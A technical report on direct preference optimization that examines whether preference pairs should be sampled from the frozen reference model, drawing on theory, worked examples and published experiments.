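# Training a language model on preference pairs written by its own reference model

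## How one model comes to supply both the starting point and the training pairs

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, mark the better response in each pair, and adjust the model's weights so that it favours responses like the marked ones. They usually also keep a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, and use it to measure and limit how far the trained model departs from that starting point.

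The reference model very often writes the responses in the pairs too. A stronger model or people could write them instead, and researchers disagree about how much this choice affects training and the resulting model.

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of text. The pretrained model can continue almost any passage but does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches it to do so by training it on prompts paired with good responses. The SFT model then writes two or more responses to each of a fresh set of prompts, and the responses differ because sampling involves chance. A person, another language model, or a reward model (a network that scores responses) judges which is better. The better response is labeled "chosen" and the worse one "rejected", and the two make a preference pair. Preference training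 starts from the same SFT model and changes its weights to fit the labels.

*OffSeeker* (2026), which trains an agent for long research tasks, follows this sequence closely. The SFT model made several attempts at each task. The developers paired each of the two highest-scoring attempts with each of the two lowest-scoring ones, then discarded any pair in which the preferred attempt had not scored strictly higher. That left about 21,000 pairs. The same SFT model, frozen, served as the reference.

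### Two jobs that need not go together

In *OffSeeker*, the SFT model both wrote the preference pairs and served as the reference model for training. These roles can be separated. A reference model only has to compute the probability that it would have produced a given response to a prompt, and it can do this for text from any source. Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of a textbook on preference training, recommends computing these probabilities for the whole data set once, before training, and storing them, which halves peak memory use. Since the reference model can do all its work in advance on an existing data set, it need not have written that data.

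Many preference pairs now come from models other than the one being trained. Lambert notes that in most popular data sets a leading model has rated the outputs of other models, and that in some recent ones neither response comes from the model being trained. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) likewise describes current preference data as often produced by teacher models. In this report, a reference-sampled pair is one in which the reference model wrote both responses.

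### From a judge's choice to a loss

Training needs a link between the judge's choices and the quality of the responses. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}$$

Here $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses to a prompt $x$. Each has a hidden score for how good it is, the reward $r(x,y)$, shortened to $r_1$ and $r_2$. The left-hand side is the probability that the judge prefers $y_1$, which depends only on the difference between the rewards. Equal rewards give 50%, a one-point lead for $y_1$ gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Leaving room for disagreement makes sense because judges do disagree; *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that its labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

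Developers then want a model whose responses earn high rewards without wandering far from the reference model. In symbols:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

The trained model, which papers call the policy, is $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights. The reference model is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, $\mathcal{D}$ is a collection of prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. The setting $\beta$ (beta) controls how strongly training penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference.

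The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's probability distribution is from the reference model's. To compute it, we sample responses from the trained model, divide each response's probability under the trained model by its probability under the reference model, and average the logarithms of these ratios. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, one blunt and one polite, and the reference model gives each half the time. The KL divergence is zero if training changes nothing, and about 0.37 if training raises the polite share to 90%.

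The older way to pursue this objective was to train a reward model on the judge's choices and then apply reinforcement learning, usually with an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shortcut. The objective has a known best solution, and by rearranging it they could express the reward through the model's own probabilities. Putting that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula gave them a loss, a quantity for training to make small, that needs no separate reward model:

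$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\bigl(u(y_w) - u(y_l)\bigr)\right], \qquad u(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Now $\mathcal{D}$ is a set of preference pairs, $y_w$ is the chosen response (w for "win") and $y_l$ is the rejected one. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The quantity $u(y)$ acts as an implicit reward, which is positive when the trained model gives a response a higher probability than the reference model does. The loss falls as the chosen response's implicit reward increases relative to the rejected one's. Each training step pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected one's down, and pushes harder on pairs where the rejected response currently has the higher implicit reward.

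A lower beta lets training move the model further from the reference. At the first step the two models are identical, so every ratio of their probabilities is 1, every logarithm is 0, and the loss on every pair is about 0.69, regardless of the pair's source. Suppose training then doubles the probability of a chosen response and halves that of its rejected partner. With a beta of 1, the implied chance that the chosen response wins rises from 50% to 80%. With a beta of 0.1, it rises only to 53%, so much of the loss remains and training keeps changing the model.

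The objective averages over responses generated by the model being trained, while the DPO loss uses responses from a fixed data set. The mathematics permits this substitution, but it makes it important who wrote the responses in the data set.

### The original recipe and its fallback

As Rafailov and colleagues originally described it, DPO has two steps. The first is to sample both responses to every prompt from the reference model and have people label them. The second is to minimise the loss for that reference model, that data set and the desired beta.

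*Direct Preference Optimization* also recognises that practitioners would rather reuse a public data set than generate and label a new one. If the SFT model that wrote the public pairs is available, the paper recommends using it as the reference model. If not, it advises fine-tuning a model on the chosen responses first and using that as the reference. The extra fine-tuning is meant to reduce the distribution shift between this substitute and the unavailable model that wrote the pairs. This reverses the usual order, since the reference model is fitted to existing pairs instead of generating them. It only partly corrects the shift, because the substitute has been fine-tuned only on chosen responses and may still give the rejected ones low probability.

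In the paper's experiments, the reference model wrote the pairs in only one of three tasks. For film reviews, a small model that the researchers had fine-tuned on such reviews wrote the continuations, though a sentiment classifier replaced the recipe's human judges. For summaries of Reddit posts, they borrowed human comparisons of text from what they describe as a different but similarly trained SFT model. For dialogue, they used Anthropic's public set of 170,000 conversations, whose responses came from a large unidentified model, and applied the fallback to Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter model. DPO did well on all three tasks. With GPT-4 as the judge, its summaries beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. These results are fair evidence that DPO works with borrowed pairs in models of modest size, but they don't show how much the borrowing hurt performance,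 because nobody ran the summary and dialogue tasks on pairs sampled from the reference model.

The fallback of extra fine-tuning is still in use. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) observe that methods like DPO can in principle learn from responses of any origin, but that their performance depends on how far those responses are from the model's own. They therefore treated the extra fine-tuning as one more setting to try. In one comparison, which used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the data set's own responses, the extra step left the average reward on test prompts unchanged at 0.190 but raised the length-corrected reward from 0.178 to 0.190.

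### A habit from reward-model training

When DPO appeared, it was already normal to use the same model to generate the responses being compared and to serve as the starting point and reference for training. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues sampled four continuations of each prompt from a version of GPT-2 that they called ρ, asked people to pick the best, and trained a reward model on the picks. They then initialized a policy from ρ and trained it by reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty for diverging from ρ.

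There was a good reason to use the same model for both: the reward model was trained only on ρ's writing, so its scores could be trusted only for similar text, and the KL penalty kept the policy's text similar to ρ's. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives this as one of two purposes of the KL penalty. The other is to keep the policy from settling on a single kind of answer.

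Ziegler and colleagues also saw that the arrangement would fail if the policy moved far from ρ, because the reward model would have to score text unlike anything it was trained on. As a remedy, they tested sampling from the policy as it changed, collecting new human choices, and retraining the reward model 19 times along the way. On summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time over one whose reward model was trained only on ρ's samples. On two simpler tasks, continuing a story in a positive or a descriptive style, fresh samples made almost no difference. The researchers suggest that the style tasks may have needed very little data.

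Later projects still used one model in both roles but added responses from other sources. In the summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues, the supervised model produced the first summaries for comparison, supplied the starting weights for both the policy and the reward model, and served as the reference for the KL penalty. The labellers also saw summaries from the current policy, from various baselines and from the people who had written the Reddit posts. The DPO paper reused these comparisons, so its description of them as samples from one SFT model is a simplification. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Most of the responses came from supervised models and some from models already trained with PPO.

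DPO depends more on the stored pairs than older systems did. Those systems used the pairs only to train the reward model, which then scored fresh responses from the policy as the policy trained. DPO drops the fresh responses, and, as *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* stresses, the training signal comes only from the two responses already in the data set. DPO inherited the practice of taking pairs from the starting model from those older systems, where it mattered less.

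### Fresh, stale and foreign pairs

In reinforcement learning, data are on-policy when the current version of the model being trained generated them. All other data are off-policy, including text from people, other models, or older versions of the same model. The possible writers of a preference pair fall on a scale rather than into two distinct groups.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, represent part of that scale with a single number, $s$. A generator produces the responses and receives a new copy of the trained model's weights after every $s$ weight updates. When $s$ is 1, the generator is always current and training is fully online. When $s$ is 5, 10 or 100, the generator lags behind the trained model, which they call semi-online training. When $s$ is infinity, the generator gets its weights only once, before training,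 so the pairs are reference-sampled. They set the anchor separately, keeping it fixed in some runs and updating it whenever the generator was updated in others. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) makes the same distinction in its small simulations, where offline data is a fixed set of samples from the reference model, and online data is regularly discarded and replaced with new samples from the current model.

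Reference-sampled pairs are exactly on-policy at the first step of training, when the trained model is identical to the reference model. They become less so as the model's weights change, because the pairs stay the same. The model in the earlier example learned to answer politely 90% of the time. It still trains on a data set in which half the answers are blunt, though it now gives a blunt answer only once in ten tries.

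When the preference pairs are sampled from the reference model, the KL divergence measures both how far the trained model has moved from the reference model and how off-policy its data has become. When the pairs come from another source, it measures only the first, because those pairs are off-policy from the first step, when the KL divergence is still zero.

*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) compared the probabilities that starting models gave to their own responses and to responses from UltraFeedback, a public data set with responses from many models. The comparison used 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts, with two responses from each source per prompt. Every starting model tested tended to give its own responses the higher probability.

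Papers use "on-policy" loosely. *SimPO* (2024) generated its pairs with the SFT model and calls this setup only "closer to an *on-policy* setting". *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) counts samples from either the SFT model or the current model as on-policy. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, use a stricter definition, in which on-policy DPO samples from the model partway through training. Matrenok and colleagues depart from common usage by calling responses from the model before training "off-policy" and keeping "offline" for responses that came with the data set.

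| Writer of the pair | Match with the trained model | Names in use |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model at the current step | Exact | On-policy, online |
| Recent checkpoint of the trained model | Close | On-policy; semi-online in Lanchantin and colleagues |
| Reference model | Exact at the first step, looser later | On-policy in *SIMPLEMIX*; off-policy in Matrenok and colleagues; offline in Lanchantin and colleagues |
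| Other models | Loose from the start | Off-policy |
| People | Usually looser still | Off-policy |

The loose use of "on-policy" is defensible while the trained model stays near its starting point, because the pairs are then still close to what it would write. It also distinguishes a model's own text from somebody else's, which is the contrast most practitioners care about. But some definitions are much broader. *P²-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on models that answer questions about images, calls a response on-policy if the reference model gives it a probability above some small threshold. Under that definition, it doesn't matter who wrote the response, so a sentence by a person could qualify. The threshold is also hard to set because any long response is very improbable. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of one half, the whole response has a probability of less than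 1 in 10^30. The reference model does generate all of the paper's pairs, but from altered inputs. For one type of pair, it generates the chosen response from the image plus an enlarged crop of the important region, and the rejected one from an image with part of that region erased, so neither response is a sample of what it would say given the original input.

Smaller mismatches of this sort are common. *SimPO* sampled five responses per prompt at a temperature of 0.8, which makes likely tokens even more likely, so its samples came from a slightly sharpened version of the SFT model. Ziegler and colleagues had avoided this mismatch by building the lower temperature into ρ itself before training.

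*Ultra-DPO* (2026) overstates in the other direction, describing DPO's data as off-policy and disjoint from the region where the trained model puts its probability. That may be true of borrowed pairs, but it cannot be true of reference-sampled pairs at the start of training, when the overlap is complete. How quickly the overlap shrinks needs to be measured in each run.

### What "stable" can mean

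Claims that one source of pairs makes training more stable are hard to compare, because the word has at least three meanings.

Engineers usually call training stable when the run does not diverge or collapse. Lanchantin and colleagues report that DPO training often diverged suddenly. Raising epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimiser that limits the size of updates when gradients are tiny, made this rarer. In some of their online runs on mathematics problems, responses instead collapsed to very short lengths and the reward on held-out problems fell. Pan and colleagues, summarising earlier work, warn that relying too heavily on on-policy data is likely to destabilise training.

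Stability can also mean limited drift from the reference model, as measured by the KL divergence. A run with a smoothly falling loss can still end up far from the reference. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) traces one cause. The model trains on the reference model's responses but in use has to continue from its own, and the paper finds that DPO and its relatives restrain the model only weakly once it has moved far from the reference. Limiting drift can also conflict with keeping a run healthy. In the mathematics runs, length collapse was a greater risk when the reference stayed fixed, and updating the reference along with the model reduced that risk. But updating it also removes the fixed point needed to measure total drift.

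The remaining sense is whether the finished model's behaviour holds up on prompts unlike those in training, including hostile ones written to get past its refusals. Low drift does not guarantee this, because a model that stays close to its reference keeps the reference's weaknesses. Rafailov and colleagues ran an early test without hostile prompts, giving news articles to models trained to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 rated the DPO model's summaries above the human-written ones 36% of the time, against 26% for the PPO model. Both figures are well below the 61% and 57% on Reddit posts, even though news articles are only a mild change of subject.

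## Mathematical reasons for drawing pairs from the reference model

The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution, and that solution is a reweighted copy of the reference model. For a single prompt, the objective is a sum over responses, which rearranges as follows:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right] = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*\right]$$

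$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ add up to 1 and does not depend on the trained model, so training can only change the KL term. That term is never negative and is zero only when the trained model equals $\pi^*$. The best model is therefore $\pi^*$, which multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results.

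Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and beta is 1:

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Probability × e^reward | Probability at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curt | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Adequate | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| Thorough | 0.1 | 2 | 0.74 | 0.34 |

The thorough answer has the highest reward, but the adequate answer is still slightly more common at the optimum because the thorough answer was rare in the reference model. The objective is 0.77 at this optimum, compared with 0.50 for the unchanged reference model. A model that always gave the thorough answer would score −0.30, because its KL penalty of 2.3 would exceed its reward of 2. Lowering beta shifts the optimum toward the thorough answer, which gets 66% of the probability at a beta of 0.5 and more than 99.9% at 0.1. Pan and colleagues put common settings of beta between 0.03 and 0.1, though its effect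 also depends on the scale of the rewards.

The basic argument for sampling from the reference model is that it can produce every response the optimal model would write. Under the formula, a response that the reference model never gives also has zero probability at the optimum, and no response's probability can grow by a factor of more than $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the gap between the highest and lowest rewards.

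### When the writer makes no difference

The argument is weaker than it looks, because in ideal conditions DPO reaches $\pi^*$ whoever wrote the pairs. The rearrangement that produced the DPO loss also expresses the judge's true win rate through $\pi^*$:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_2)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\right)$$

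Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) observe in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* that this equation holds whatever distribution the two responses came from. DPO fits it as a logistic regression. The expected loss on a pair is lowest when the model's predicted win rate matches the true one, and $\pi^*$ achieves that for every pair. Changing how often a pair appears changes its weight in the total loss, but $\pi^*$ still minimizes that total. In the example, this is true whether the data set compares the thorough and curt answers once in a thousand pairs or constantly.

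This requires unlimited data, correct labels, a model flexible enough to represent $\pi^*$, and comparisons that link every response to every other, directly or through a chain. Real training does not fully meet any of these conditions, so the case for reference sampling depends on how training behaves with finite data and imperfect models.

Preference labels can violate the Bradley-Terry model in a way that more data does not fix. The model gives each response one score, so among three responses, two of the comparisons determine the third. If thorough beats adequate 88% of the time and adequate beats curt 88% of the time, then thorough must beat curt 98% of the time. If judges prefer thorough to curt only 90% of the time, their preferences don't fit the model, even though they rank the answers consistently. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference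 Optimization*, measure these violations with what they call triangle-curl. They add the log-odds of the three comparisons around a triangle of responses, square the sum, and average over random triangles. The result is zero exactly when Bradley-Terry holds. When it is not zero, they prove that some excess loss remains however large the network, assuming bounded scores and preferences.

Their theorems assume that both responses come independently from one common distribution. Pairs sampled from the reference model satisfy this assumption, but pairs that compare a teacher's answer with a student's do not. The theorems don't show which common distribution is best, but the choice matters when no set of scores fits every comparison, because minimizing the loss then fits the most frequent pairs best. Suppose judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 80% of the time. If all three pairs are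 sampled equally often, the model learns equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair. If C is rarely sampled, the model learns to score A above B. Sampling from the reference model therefore favors accuracy on comparisons between responses that the trained model is likely to give, at least early in training. The same reasoning applies when preferences do obey Bradley-Terry but the model is too restricted to express the reward, a case that Wills and colleagues credit to Gopalan and colleagues (2026).

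### Responses that the samples miss

With finite data, some good responses never appear in a pair. A response with a probability of 0.01 appears among two samples about 2% of the time, and among 64 samples about 47% of the time. The thorough answer, which has a probability of 0.1, appears in 19% of pairs.

Reference sampling thus covers common responses densely and rare ones hardly at all, which is a problem when beta is low. Suppose the reference model gives a particular response once in a million tries, and that response has a reward of 2 while all others have a reward of 0. At a beta of 0.1, the optimum gives that response 99.8% of the probability, yet any practical number of samples would probably miss it. A person or a stronger model might write it, so borrowed pairs can have better coverage than reference-sampled ones.

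Pan and colleagues present a theorem that if a high-reward response lies outside the distribution that supplied the pairs, a gradient step on the DPO loss leaves its probability unchanged. Their proof assumes that training can change the log-ratio of each response, $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, without affecting the others. But a language model's responses share almost all their parameters, and their probabilities have to sum to 1. It is therefore safer to conclude only that an absent response gets no direct signal, since its probability can still change.

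Training on preference pairs can change the probability of an answer that appears in none of them. Suppose three answers differ only in warmth, at levels 0, 1 and 2, and each has a reference probability of one third. Suppose also that the model has a single adjustable weight, on warmth, and that the pairs compare only levels 0 and 1, with level 1 chosen 73% of the time. With a beta of 1, the best-fitting weight is 1. The probability of the level-2 answer, which appears in no pair, then rises from 33% to 67%. The probability of the level-1 answer falls from 33% to 24%, even though it was usually chosen.

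In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) ran simulations with and without features shared between responses. In one, 16 shared features described 100 responses, and 10,000 preference pairs covered only 50 of those responses. DPO raised the probability of the best response even though no pair contained it, while the average log-probability of the chosen responses fell. In another, 500 responses shared no features, and the pairs covered half of them. The unseen responses also gained probability on average, but the gains were unrelated to their quality.

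That last result contradicts Pan and colleagues' theorem as literally stated. The DPO loss depends on the ratio between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses but does not constrain their total, so the probability of all other responses can grow or shrink. Real models are closer to the simulation with shared features, which is encouraging, but the features a model shares between responses need not be the ones judges care about.

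### How much coverage DPO needs

Song and colleagues also work out how much coverage a guarantee requires. Their analysis assumes that the reference model wrote the pairs, so it applies directly to reference sampling. They compare two conditions. Global coverage requires a constant $C$ such that, for every possible policy $\pi$ and every response,

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C$$

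Local coverage requires this only of policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage. Suppose the reference model splits its probability evenly between two equally good answers and never gives a third answer. A trained model that gives the three answers 45%, 45% and 10% of the time has the same DPO loss as one that stays at 50%, 50% and 0%, because the probabilities of both covered answers have fallen by the same factor. But its KL divergence from the reference is infinite. They also show that DPO can still fail under the stricter assumption that the implicit reward is nearly right for each covered response, not just for the difference between two.

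Online reinforcement learning with a bounded reward model needs only local coverage. It samples from the model being trained, so the KL penalty accounts for any probability that shifts to unusual responses. If the learned rewards stay between $-R'$ and $R'$, the final KL divergence cannot exceed $2R'/\beta$.

The difference is smaller in practice than in the theorems. Language models give every response some probability, so $C$ is always finite and DPO's guarantee formally holds: the shortfall from the optimum is at most of order $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the implicit reward. But long responses are so improbable that $C$ can exceed $10^{30}$, which makes the bound too loose to be useful. The local constant can also be exponentially large, and Song and colleagues have to assume that it isn't.

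The mechanism behind the theorems still seems sound, and Song and colleagues tested a remedy based on it, called HyPO. It keeps the DPO loss on stored pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh, unlabelled responses from the trained model. For a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model summarising Reddit posts, HyPO reduced the KL divergence from 69 under DPO to 49 and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44% to 50.5%. Both methods used the same stored pairs, so the gain came from the fresh samples. HyPO still did worse than published results for PPO, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that their theory may not explain all of PPO's advantage.

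Drawing pairs from the reference model therefore does not make offline DPO safe. The pairs match the trained model's outputs at the start of training, but they do not prevent the model from shifting toward responses that the reference model rarely or never writes.

### What DPO converges to

A formula from Pan and colleagues ties the end point of DPO to the two halves of the data. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of the chosen responses and $\pi_l$ that of the rejected ones. Then

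$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

DPO raises the probability of a response that is more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones, and a low beta exaggerates the difference. This doesn't depend on the Bradley-Terry model. When beta is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, their distribution $\pi_l$ cancels with $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and DPO learns to imitate the chosen responses.

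The derivation assumes that the chosen and rejected responses in a pair are independent draws. Labelling breaks this assumption, because the judge assigns the labels by comparing the two responses. If the rejected response is strong, the chosen one is probably strong too.

In the three-answer example, if the reference model writes both responses and the judge follows Bradley-Terry, the curt, adequate and thorough answers make up 47%, 37% and 16% of the chosen responses, and 73%, 23% and 4% of the rejected ones. With a beta of 1, the formula gives a final model of 31%, 38% and 31%. The true optimum is 28%, 38% and 34%, so the formula is a decent approximation here. The imitation shortcut is a poor one. It predicts 47%, 37% and 16% because it assumes that the rejected responses look like the reference model's ordinary output, when the judge's choices have made worse answers more common among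 them.

The shortcut does fit data in which a person or a stronger model writes every chosen response and the reference model writes every rejected one, with no judge deciding which is which. Pan and colleagues study a variant in which the current model writes the rejected responses. They prove that, when beta is small, DPO in this variant amounts almost entirely to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses plus a KL penalty. The gradient of a model's log-probability averages to zero over the model's own samples. To a first approximation, then, the terms that lower the probability of rejected responses cancel out, leaving only those that raise the probability of chosen ones.

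They also conclude that a model can't reasonably be expected to be much better than its chosen responses, which holds for the imitation case but is contradicted as a general rule by their own formula. In the example with a beta of 0.1, the formula puts more than 99% of the probability on the thorough answer, which made up only 16% of the chosen responses. The limit is closer to the best response in the data than to the average chosen one, and for reference-sampled pairs, the quality of that best response depends on how many samples the developers draw.

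### The first training step

In the *P²-DPO* paper on image questions, Zhang and colleagues give a separate argument for reference sampling. They argue that DPO can't learn from a chosen response that the reference model would never give, because the gradient vanishes. Each pair's gradient is weighted by $\sigma(u(y_l) - u(y_w))$, where $y_w$ is the chosen response, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $u$ is DPO's implicit reward, beta times the log of the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's. In their argument, the reference probability of $y_w$ goes to zero. Because this probability is the denominator in $u(y_w)$, $u(y_w)$ goes to infinity and the weight goes to zero.

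The trained model and the reference model start out identical, so it is a mistake to shrink the reference probability while holding the trained model's probability fixed. Even a response with a probability of $10^{-30}$ begins with an implicit reward of zero, so the weight on every pair at the first step is exactly 1/2, whoever wrote it.

The rest of the gradient doesn't vanish either. When training raises a token's log-probability, it pushes up the token's score with a strength of one minus the token's probability. The push is 0.5 for a token with probability 0.5 and 0.99 for one with probability 0.01. Unlikely text therefore produces larger pushes at the start. This is a reason to expect borrowed pairs to disturb a model more, which is the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues fear.

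A problem similar to their worry does arise later in training. With a beta of 0.1, the pair's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.1 once the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one has grown by a factor of about 3.5 billion. If the whole gain goes to the chosen response, one that began at $10^{-30}$ is then at about $10^{-21}$. DPO now gives the pair little weight, but the model will still never produce the response in practice. Such a pair can change what the model produces only through shared parameters, by making similar but likelier responses more common.

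Zhang and colleagues also say that the KL penalty confines the trained model to responses that the reference model could give. This holds for $\pi^*$, which gives zero probability to any response whose reference probability is exactly zero, but Song and colleagues' counterexample shows that DPO training can produce a model that is not confined in this way.

Another result of Pan and colleagues gives a better argument about early training. Under the same idealisation of separate dials, training raises a response in the data if it wins more often against its partners than the current model predicts. At the first step, the model predicts a 50% win rate for every response. Against other samples from the reference model, the adequate answer in the example wins 62% of the time, so training raises it. This is correct because its share started at 30% and its optimal share is 38%. If its only partners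 were thorough answers from a stronger model, it would win 27% of the time and training would lower it. A full set of comparisons would eventually correct this, but a short run might end first. Partners sampled from the reference model are the right comparison at the start because they reflect what the model currently produces.

### Sampling from the target or from a blend

Several researchers argue that another sampler would be better than the reference model. Liu and colleagues argue that the pairs should ideally come from the target $\pi^*$, since the aim is to estimate it. Nobody can sample from $\pi^*$ directly, so they approximate it. They train a reward model on existing human comparisons, draw 64 candidates per prompt from the SFT model, and accept each candidate with probability $e^{(r - r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward among the candidates still available.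 They stop at eight acceptances, pair up the accepted responses, and use the reward model to label the pairs.

In the three-answer example with a beta of 1, this rule accepts 14% of curt answers, 37% of adequate ones and every thorough one. These make up 28%, 38% and 34% of the accepted answers, which are exactly the optimal shares. With an infinite beta the rule would accept everything, which is ordinary reference sampling, while with a beta of zero it would keep only the top-scoring candidates.

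Liu and colleagues tested the method on a 770-million-parameter T5 model with the DPO loss. A larger language model judged the responses against those in the data set. On Reddit summaries, unfiltered samples from the SFT model gave a win rate of 69.0% and filtered ones 71.9%. On dialogue, the figures were 39.6% and 41.0%. The difference was larger when human raters chose the best of three systems. They picked the filtered version 48% of the time on summaries and the unfiltered version 10%; on dialogue, the figures were 31% and 22%. The third system was trained directly on the original human comparisons, whose responses came from other models. Raters preferred it to the unfiltered version on summaries (21%) but not on dialogue (15%). The comparison with this third system is hard to interpret because switching to the SFT model's samples also replaced human labels with the reward model's.

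The filtered pairs still come from the reference model, since the SFT model wrote all 64 candidates. A response that isn't among them can't get into the data. Filtering changes which candidates training uses, and it is only as good as the reward model.

The theoretical argument also has a gap, because a logistic regression does not generally need its data to come from the distribution it is estimating. Shi, Zhou and Du (2024) offer firmer support in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*. They bound how far the trained model falls short of the optimum by the average error in the implicit reward difference, over pairs with one response from $\pi^*$ and one from the trained model, so errors on pairs that rarely arise this way do little harm. At the start of training, the trained model is the reference model, so sampling from the reference model exactly matches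 the distribution of one response in each pair.

Their main result bounds how quickly the error shrinks during training. They study a table of responses in which each has its own adjustable score, and assume exact gradients and rewards between 0 and 1. If the sampler draws both responses uniformly, the error after $T$ steps is at most $0.588^T$. They propose mixing uniform pairs with pairs in which one response comes more often from those that training has raised and the other from those it has lowered. The bound then becomes $0.611^{2^T-1}$. After five steps, the bound is about 0.07 for uniform sampling and 0.0000002 for the mixture. The mixture helps because the sigmoid flattens when one response is much better than the other, so such pairs give too weak a correction. Drawing them more often compensates. With noisy gradients the advantage shrinks, and the mixture converges at a linear rate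 until the error reaches a floor set by the noise.

Shi and colleagues classify ordinary DPO as uniform sampling whether its pairs come from the reference model or the current model, so their rates give no reason to prefer one over the other. The classification is loose, since no language model samples uniformly from all possible responses, and the theorems don't cover shared parameters. The two did differ in their language-model tests. After three rounds on a safety data set, models trained on reference-sampled pairs beat the original model 73.3% of the time, compared with 78.3% for those trained on the current model's pairs and 80.7% for those trained on a practical version of the mixture. The same reward model labelled the training pairs and judged the results, so training and evaluation used the same standard, but the results only show how well the models met that reward model's preferences.

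Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, arrive at nearly the same sampler from a different direction. They ask when a step that lowers the DPO loss also climbs the true objective, the one with the judge's real reward in it. Their sampler draws half of the pairs from the current model. For the other half, it draws one response from each of two altered versions of that model:

$$\pi^{+}(y) \propto \pi_\theta(y)\, e^{u(y)}, \qquad \pi^{-}(y) \propto \pi_\theta(y)\, e^{-u(y)}$$

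The first version of the model exaggerates what training has changed so far, and the second partly undoes it. Feng and colleagues prove that with such pairs and suitable weights on prompts, the DPO gradient points in the same direction as that of the true objective, up to a second-order error. They also show that the parameter estimates are most precise in the directions where the objective is most sensitive. In practice, they make the change token by token by combining the scores of the current and reference models. The adjustment is slight with a beta of 0.1, since the first version uses 1.1 times the current model's scores minus 0.1 times the reference model's.

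At the first step, $u$ is zero for every response. Both altered versions are then identical to the reference model, so the sampler reduces to plain reference sampling, as does the practical sampler of Shi and colleagues. These theories supply the best mathematical argument against relying on the reference model, but even under them, pairs should be drawn from it at the start of training. A fixed set of reference-sampled pairs departs from the theories only once training has moved the model away from the reference.

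For that reason, Feng and colleagues ran their main comparison in the second round, starting every run from the same model. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on dialogue prompts and used a reward model in place of human judges. Plain sampling from the current model ended with an average reward of −10.16 and a KL divergence from the reference of 35.2, while PILAF ended with −9.80 and 25.0. PILAF also matched the other methods' final rewards after about 40% less training, though each pair took about one and a half times as much computation to generate. When they instead sampled new pairs at every step, the rewards were almost equal, at −4.96 and −4.88, but PILAF again had the lower divergence, 15.4 against 21.5.

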